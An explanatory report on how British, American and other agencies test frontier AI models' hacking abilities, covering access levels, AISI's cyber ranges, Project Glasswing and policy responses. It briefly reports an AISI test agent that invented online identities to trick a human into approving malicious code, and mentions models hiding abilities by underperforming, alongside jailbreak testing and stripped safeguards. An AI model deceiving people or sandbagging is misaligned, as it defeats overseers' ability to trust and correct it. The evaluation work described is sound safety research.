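# How national cybersecurity agencies assess frontier AI models and work with their developers

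## The agencies, the models and what an assessment involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The skills that let these models write and repair software also let them find ways to break into it, so several governments test the models for hacking ability, mostly under voluntary agreements with the developers.

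The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023, at first by putting questions to chatbots. In August 2024 its American counterpart, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST presented these as only a start. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the two institutes then jointly examined o1 before OpenAI released it that December. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to release, and agencies that defend national networks began to seek access to it.

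### Four kinds of public body

Britain has an example of each kind of body involved. GCHQ is a signals intelligence agency that intercepts and decrypts foreign communications and answers to the Foreign Secretary. Its staff know how states hack because hacking is part of their own work, and they have classified knowledge of what hostile services can do. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's national cybersecurity agency, is part of GCHQ and so comes under the same minister. It defends networks and advises on cyber risk, and through that work it learns things that no AI laboratory knows, such as how long a water company takes to install a fix or how recent intruders got in.

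The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for AI policy, and answers to its Secretary of State. AISI specialises in getting the best performance out of models and in getting past their restrictions. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for its work with developers: to help governments understand the risks and to help the companies secure their systems. The department's officials know the industry, the law and the budget, and they depend on the technical bodies to learn what a given model can do.

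Other countries divide the work differently.

| Body | Kind | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), US | Signals intelligence agency | Secretary of Defense |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), US | National cybersecurity agency | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | AI testing institute | Secretary of Commerce, through NIST |
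| Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada | Signals intelligence agency | Minister of National Defence |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre) | National cybersecurity agency, part of CSE | Minister of National Defence |
| Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany | National cybersecurity agency | Federal Minister of the Interior |
| ENISA, European Union | Cybersecurity agency | No minister; a board of member states and the European Commission |

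CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and press reports have called it CAISSI since autumn 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy across US departments. Which minister an agency answers to matters once a model becomes a political issue. In Canada, for instance, AI minister Evan Solomon announced the government's access to Anthropic's model, but the agency that obtained the access answers to the defence minister.

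### Why hacking ability brought the cyber agencies in

In February 2025, the British government changed "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security" and narrowed the institute's work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that the change risked leaving harms such as bias and discrimination unaddressed. A signals intelligence agency has decades of experience with hacking but little to offer on bias.

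A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the software should prevent. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Until recently, finding a zero-day in well-maintained software and building an exploit for it took rare expertise, and states employed many of the people who had it. Their agencies use some zero-days against foreign targets and report others to the makers. A model that finds flaws and builds exploits cheaply could give a criminal gang a capability that only states used to have. It could also disrupt an agency's operations, because makers soon fix flaws that everyone can find.

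By spring 2026, Anthropic's new model could complete 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises. Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to develop exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join those blocks into a complete attack, and that this was a primary reason for limiting its release.

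### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would instead use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The company said the first group included roughly 50 organisations in total.

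It backed the decision with examples. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They included suppliers of power, water and health care. The test for admission, given in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was whether a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company thought a major attack could affect more than 100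 million people. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* lists three public bodies among the new members: ENISA, NATO and South Korea's internet security agency. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, so partners would have only a short head start. On 6 October it announced that Glasswing's members would move into a wider scheme for security professionals, with three tiers of access and newer models.

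By 22 May, the partners and Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Most of that total relies on the partners' own reports, and they have good reason not to publish details of unrepaired flaws. The figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, can be examined more closely. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings there as high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings, Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which holds only if the checked cases are typical of the rest.

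Repairs went far more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, and 75 had been fixed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied the figures to a security mailing list, shows that the company had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 fixes. Part of the gap arose because the usual 90 days for a repair had not run out. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

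### Doubts about the danger and the motive

Critics first questioned Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, head of President Trump's council of technology advisers, said in The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) that "Anthropic has a history of scare tactics", but added that the world had to take the threat seriously. In the same article, Alex Stamos of the security startup Corridor mocked the company's "marketing schtick" but also thought the threat from AI hackers was real. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Scientific American for *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* that organisations seldom lose money by predicting calamity. He called the model a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors saw it as more of the same.

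The most concrete doubts come from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program used in phones, cars and servers. A scan of curl with the model produced five vulnerabilities that the report labelled "confirmed". After some hours of work, his team accepted only one, of low severity. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the hype was "primarily marketing". In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent him 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and his team accepted five, all of low severity (*curl on OSS-Scanner*).

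This is good evidence about curl, but curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in existence, and Stenberg himself says the model may do better elsewhere. The model did find something serious in OpenBSD, which is also known for being heavily checked. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a vulnerability. Of the 45 reports in the November batch, 41 described a real problem in the code, close to the 90.6% that Anthropic had published for its own checked findings, but the curl team declined to call most of them vulnerabilities. A raw count of flaws is therefore of little use to an agency until somebody has settled what qualifies.

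Stenberg also wrote that all modern models are now good at finding security flaws, which challenges the case for restriction more than his other observation does. If he is right, withholding one model gives defenders less time than the announcement implied, and an agency that studies only that model is studying too few.

### Levels of access

What an agency can conclude about a model depends on what the developer provides. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to work with it. A developer can provide a lot of one and little of another, and Charnock and colleagues think that detailed documents are of limited use to testers who have only a few days to read them. Still, agencies' arrangements with developers can be roughly ordered by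 how much the developer shares, from a conversation to access to its own files.

The most distant arrangement is a briefing. Anthropic was already talking to US officials about the offensive and defensive abilities of Mythos Preview when it announced the model. In a briefing, officials learn what the developer plans to release, when, and to whom, which may be enough for them to warn banks. But the developer produced and selected the results they hear, and they cannot check them.

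Use of the finished product comes next. Glasswing members get this kind of access, and Canada's government obtained the model this way in June, as Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reported. An agency that runs a model on its own systems learns how many real flaws they contain and how many staff hours it takes to separate those from false alarms. It learns much less about attackers, because they start outside the network and ignore the terms of use, while the agency scans its own code for purposes the developer has approved.

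With test access to a released model, an agency runs structured experiments. It gives the model tasks with known solutions, repeats the runs, and gives rival models the same tasks so that it can compare scores. The agency uses the model as the public does, so it can find out what an ordinary criminal could get from it. But the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, may hide what it could do without them. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of queries can leave too few runs for a statistically sound result. Testing at this stage also cannot reveal a problem before the public has the model.

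When an agency tests a model before release, the developer can still repair a safeguard or hold the model back. Anthropic left AISI out of the early testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that a later review can still find problems but misses the period when safeguards can change before launch. The usual weakness of pre-release testing is a lack of time. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have and catch obvious dangers, but they can seldom build new tests or repeat failed ones. The developer may also go on changing the model after they finish.

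Testers remove a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability. The developer supplies a version without the training to refuse, or switches off the filters that screen requests and answers. For their tests in 2025, AISI and CAISI received models at every stage from completely unprotected to fully protected, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Comparing these versions lets testers measure how much the safeguards achieve. The unprotected model's score is a better guide to the worst case, but the model may be capable of more. The score depends on the testers' skill in drawing out the model's abilities and on how much computing they can afford. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when its runs reached the spending limit. Such a test also doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to obtain the unprotected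 model.

At the closest level, testers inspect the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, or the developer's internal records. At the levels before this, testers mostly send the model requests and read its outputs, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access and describes as typical of most current outside evaluations. Testers who can see and alter a model's internal states may find abilities that questioning does not reveal, including abilities that a model hides by deliberately underperforming. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this on a closed commercial model. Records are easier to share. In 2025 Anthropic gave the two institutes the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and its detailed content rules, so that they knew where to look. Internal test reports can also reveal results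 that the developer left out of its summary. Inspecting weights or records cannot show how the model would perform against a real network with people defending it.

### Three questions an assessment may answer

The word "assessment" covers three different inquiries, which public arguments about a model often confuse. One is about what the model can do. A test gives strong evidence of this when the model succeeds but only weak evidence when it fails. AISI's test networks had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The institute also cautioned that the model's failure to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment revealed little about its skill at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in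 the ordinary office part of the network.

A model's safeguards can be strong or weak however dangerous the model is, so testers assess them separately. They act as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards. A jailbreak that works on many kinds of forbidden request proves that the safeguards are flawed, but testers who find none after a month may have missed one. In 2025, a finding by government testers led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. NIST credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of Mythos-class models.

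Ministers have to decide what the country should do about it. Much of that decision depends on how soon others will have the same ability and how fast hospitals and power companies can install repairs, rather than on the model itself. The figure of 75 fixes for 530 reported flaws is more useful here than any test score. National cybersecurity agencies are the natural source of such advice, and they can give it without having tested anything. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* tells organisations to install updates more often, spend less time testing each one first, and disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet. It advises operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for long periods cut off from outside networks. The guidance names Mythos only as an example and asks readers to assume that attackers of every level may have similar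 tools.

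## United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre

AISI uses two kinds of test to measure how well a model can hack. Short tasks test one skill at a time. A cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, tests whether the model can combine those skills into a complete attack. AISI published results from ranges in April and December 2026, and the NCSC advised British organisations based on those results.

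### Testing one skill at a time

The short tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, a format that hackers use for practice and competitions. A tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model must exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. Marking is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. AISI has 96 of these tasks. Some involve finding flaws in a program or website, and others involve reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) or breaking encryption.

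AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the institute uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Eighteen suit a technical person who is new to security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require roughly one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. The model gets five attempts at each task, and its score at each level is its average success rate. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, though it allowed 50 million on the harder levels when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Because there are only eight expert tasks, each accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score at that level, so a small gap between two models there means little.

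A real intrusion combines dozens of such tasks across many machines, and a model that is good at each one may still fail to carry out the whole sequence. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also explains that AISI moved beyond the short tasks because they were unrealistic, fairly simple, and barely represented monitoring by defenders. AISI, which had been adapting public challenges, began to build its own ranges with varied operating systems and realistic network layouts.

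### Testing a whole attack

The range AISI used in April 2026, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections, and its designers placed weaknesses along a path of 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network, as if an intruder had already got in, and must copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To do this, it has to map the network, steal login details and use them to move from machine to machine.

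A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act. In the original tests on The Last Ones, AISI used a standard agent program that works in a loop, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model writes some reasoning and a command, the program runs the command, and the model reads the result before choosing its next command. The model can use the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. When a long run produces more text than the model can read at once, the program condenses the earlier part.

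Each run may use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that using all of them costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Models generally get further with more tokens, so a range score applies only to the token limit used.

Results also depend on luck, since one early mistake can waste a run, so AISI usually repeats the exercise ten times and reports both the average number of steps and the number of complete attacks. AISI says the record of steps alone can't show whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or is unable to keep a long plan going. The human baseline is even less certain, because AISI has estimated, not measured, the time an expert would need to finish The Last Ones, which it puts at about 20 hours.

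### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

The averages are also less dramatic than the headline result. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of its ten runs got past whatever had stopped earlier models and completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Those three runs matter most to defenders, because an attacker can also make ten attempts.

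A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the increase from three could be due to chance. The same version completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, and the result showed that AISI was right to be cautious about the first version's failure there.

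The Last Ones simulation was an easy target because it had a planted attack route and no defenders. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that by the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing the whole simulation.

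### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the American security company SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run.

The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) is the fullest press account of its design. The network uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, with one installation each for corporate staff, network management and research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection, software that monitors each computer for malicious activity, runs automatically.

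AISI told the models to recover the password hash of the research section's built-in administrator but gave them no hint of how to do it. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an intruder can often log in with the hash itself.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | 32 steps, planted by the designers | None planted |
| Defences | No defensive tools or defenders | Endpoint protection and hardened settings; no defenders |
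| Starting point | Inside the network | A machine with network access and no login; a setup error let it reach internal servers |
| Goal | Copy data from an internal database | Recover an administrator's password hash |
| Complete attacks | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 (April) | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated technical fault cut off a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to finishing The Last Ones, failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs are much firmer evidence than three in ten, since they make a true success rate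 below 70% very unlikely. The $168 covers only tokens at public prices, and an attacker can't simply buy the unprotected version that AISI tested.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. Both the models' methods and their success rate surprised the testers. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

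The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it, and concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. A model reaches that level under OpenAI's criteria if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Zero Energy provides evidence about the second criterion but little about the first, because it is a single simulated network.

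The security company Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, says the model did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This may be compatible with the Zero Energy result, because Zero Energy was hardened but lacked several protections.

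### From the range to a real network

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, whereas a criminal with an ordinary account would first have to get past OpenAI's filters. Those filters stop protecting people once models outside a company's control have the same abilities. AISI found in the summer that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who simply asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks.

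Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. His forecast depends on open models staying four to six months behind closed ones. AISI was more cautious, saying that its comparison could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made in April.

The test's biggest gap is its lack of defenders. Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches for intruders and can disconnect a machine or lock an account, but Zero Energy had no such team, human or AI. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert team to step in, so the test can't show whether the models would have finished against one. Irregular's scores give a reason to doubt that they would. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 100% to 85% on finding and exploiting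 flaws, but the two were almost level on evading detection, at 52% and 51%. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Haigh thinks attacks like these would be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody reacts in time.

The setup error, a mistake in the range's router, removed a different part of the attack. It let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected servers, including those that check logins for the whole network, without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. The models still had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that they began from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but poor evidence of whether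 they can break in. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version. Experts overlooked the router setting despite spending five months securing the network, and ordinary companies make similar mistakes, which attackers could exploit.

Some omissions also made the network easier to attack from within. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. Intruders often use stolen login secrets to move between computers, so a company that uses Credential Guard may be harder to attack than the range was. The range's software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward, so the results overstate how well the models would do against a company that installs updates immediately, though many companies don't.

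It is less clear whether the network's size and layout made it easier or harder to attack than a real one. The range was small and had no cloud services, while most organisations now use outside providers to check identities and run part of their security. Taking over Active Directory doesn't show that a model could take over those providers' services. But the range also had no employees to trick and no forgotten old servers, both of which real attackers exploit. Haigh suggested that the simulated network may have been more secure than many live ones.

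The lack of an internet connection and of human guidance also held the models back, and AISI says better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, though they may be more likely to be used that way at first.

In a separate project outside its ranges, AISI had models look for weaknesses in a cloud system. One found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The project tested only one system, and a sympathetic tester had set the model to work on it, but the result suggests that the skills the ranges measure also apply outside them.

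The evidence is strong that these models can take over a well-configured Windows network when they start inside it and nobody responds. AISI's test doesn't show whether they could do so against an alert security team. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that assessments now need active defenders because models have become too capable for the simpler settings. Such tests cost far more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Zero Energy is also limited because, once two models succeed every time, it can distinguish them only by how much time and money they use.

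### Who tests and who advises

AISI's tests can show that a model beat Zero Energy, but not how many British companies have networks that well defended. The NCSC has a better idea from working with those companies, and Haigh drew on that experience in the NCSC's companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also wrote that the Zero Energy result didn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

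The NCSC also contributes before a test. AISI consulted it while building the new series of ranges, and the NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's security design. Diario TI, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal. If so, the models found in hours a route that specialists had missed when reviewing the design, though the router error may have created a route that wasn't in the design.

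The NCSC turned the test's finding into advice for organisations. Haigh told them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, repair flaws in internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and disconnect old systems that they can't scan, update or monitor. Until they do, they should assume that intruders may already be inside those systems. The test results gave Haigh a reason to demand that organisations act sooner, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that he acknowledged none of the advice was new.

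The NCSC reportedly gets access to frontier models through AISI. The NCSC relied on AISI's runs for its December post and for its estimate of how far behind the open models are. It also publishes its own forecasts of how attackers will use AI.

The two bodies are also starting to work together on AI agents that misbehave. Some incidents have happened during testing. Public Digital (2026), a consultancy, described an AISI test in which an agent hit an obstacle and chose to invent online identities to persuade a human to approve malicious code. After several incidents at evaluations that summer, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in an NCSC statement that relying on detection after the event would not be enough. In October the government asked AISI, the NCSC and the culture department, which now handles digital matters, to work out how to contain such agents.

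### How findings reach ministers

AISI did its April work inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham abolished that department when he became prime minister in July 2026, and AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, records the change. By September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson was speaking for the institute. GCHQ, including the NCSC, stayed under the Foreign Secretary.

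The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* A new AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office, with an adviser to the prime minister, directs the government's overall AI strategy. In September the government appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These arrangements formally give AISI a shorter route to the prime minister than it had in April.

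On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, published an open letter to business leaders, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. The letter quoted AISI's finding that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. Kendall asked company boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and pointed them to the NCSC's guidance. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar appeal in a letter to the Financial Times.

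Kendall's letter came quickly by government standards, but it was not binding. In October Narayan promised to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems, where earlier trials had already led to repairs. He also promised to consider new rules on reporting AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes him as saying that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. That is still much longer than the hours the NCSC now recommends for exposed systems.

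Narayan said developers should not release a system whose risks they can't adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She has a point. When AISI finds a model dangerous, a minister can press the company and warn the public, but the plans in Narayan's speech included no new way to stop its release.

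### Should the tester sit inside GCHQ?

Britain could have given this work to GCHQ, which already employs people who understand hacking. The first argument for keeping AISI outside GCHQ is that AISI can publish its findings. It published the scores, the costs and a long list of caveats about Zero Energy, including its own mistake with the router. Readers could therefore see that the result concerned an attacker who was already inside the network. A signals intelligence agency has good reasons to keep such findings secret, but a secret finding would not have helped Haigh persuade a hospital or a water company to change its plans. The drawback of publishing is that attackers also learned that $168 of computing was enough for the attack.

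Recruitment is another reason. GCHQ employs only British citizens and puts them through months of security vetting, and much of their work stays secret for the rest of their careers. People who are good at getting the best out of AI models can earn a great deal in industry, and many want to publish, which a civilian institute can give them more freedom to do. This advantage could easily be lost, however. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned after the July reorganisation that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. A team inside GCHQ would probably have been spared the reorganisation.

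Developers may also find a civilian tester easier to trust. A company that gave GCHQ a model without safeguards would also be giving it a hacking tool, and the company's foreign customers might object. It is hard to tell how much the separation reassures anyone, because AISI and the NCSC work closely together and are part of the same government.

The strongest argument for moving the work into GCHQ is that GCHQ has classified knowledge of hostile states' methods, including which methods defenders fail to notice. AISI was struck by the originality of the Astra models' techniques, but only people with that knowledge could judge whether a foreign intelligence service already uses them. Some findings also need GCHQ's specialists. In December, for example, the NCSC confirmed that newly discovered weaknesses in widely used cryptography were real. AISI can ask for help, as it did when it designed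 Zero Energy, but specialists who only comment on a test's design have less influence over it than colleagues who help to run it.

Having two bodies also creates duplication, since each needs scarce staff who understand both hacking and AI. The NCSC currently avoids much of the overlap by relying on AISI's tests, but this makes it dependent on AISI's access to models. When the US government kept new American models from AISI in September 2026, the NCSC also lost its reported route to them.

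On the evidence so far, separating AISI from the NCSC has served Britain well. The December warning was useful because AISI could publish it and the NCSC could explain what it meant for real companies, and neither could easily have done both. The arrangement looks weakest for what AISI has to do next, which is to find out whether a model can beat a capable security team. That requires capable defenders inside the cyber range and a realistic idea of what they would miss, and GCHQ employs most of the people in government who know this.

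## United States: the NSA tries Mythos on classified systems

In the first half of 2026, the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, tested Anthropic's frontier model Mythos on real, classified US government networks. Most of what the public knows about the result comes from one sentence by a senator. The NSA had obtained the model while its parent, the Department of Defense, was trying to push Anthropic out of government work.

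### A supplier the Pentagon had blacklisted

In January 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the talks collapsed. In February President Trump ordered all government agencies to stop using the company's services, according to Engadget's *The NSA is reportedly using Anthropic's new model Mythos*. In early March his administration named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category that includes the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic sued, and by June two courts had issued contradictory rulings.

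In April, while government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security, the NSA was using Mythos Preview, according to two people cited in Axios' *Scoop*. One of them said other parts of the department were using it too. The NSA was one of about 40 organisations with access, most of which Anthropic had not named. A US official later said that the agency's red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, got their authority to use the model from Project Glasswing, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Their access apparently didn't depend on the contract that the Pentagon had abandoned.

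CISA, which defends the networks of civilian agencies and advises power companies and hospitals, had no access to Mythos that spring, so it couldn't use the model to scan civilian government systems. Britain's NCSC could at least work from AISI's results. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* described "a patchwork of agencies" in the American government that had the model, including the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute.

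### From Microsoft's software to classified networks

In the earliest account of its work with Mythos, the NSA used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's software and compared it with the agency's other tools, according to Curry (2026), *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. The model's speed and efficiency reportedly impressed the agency. Officials didn't say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew of them. If the agency keeps a private list of flaws in Microsoft's products, it could check the model's findings against information that no civilian tester has.

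The classified tests became public on 11 June at a Senate Banking Committee hearing. The committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing* (2026) presents the hearing as mainly about the economy, consumers and competition with China. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release.

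The Economist quoted him, and social media users soon turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. No outsider had broken in. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", though he was reasoning from general knowledge, not a description of the test. He later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd, who had spoken of hours instead of weeks, but about red teams testing internal networks.

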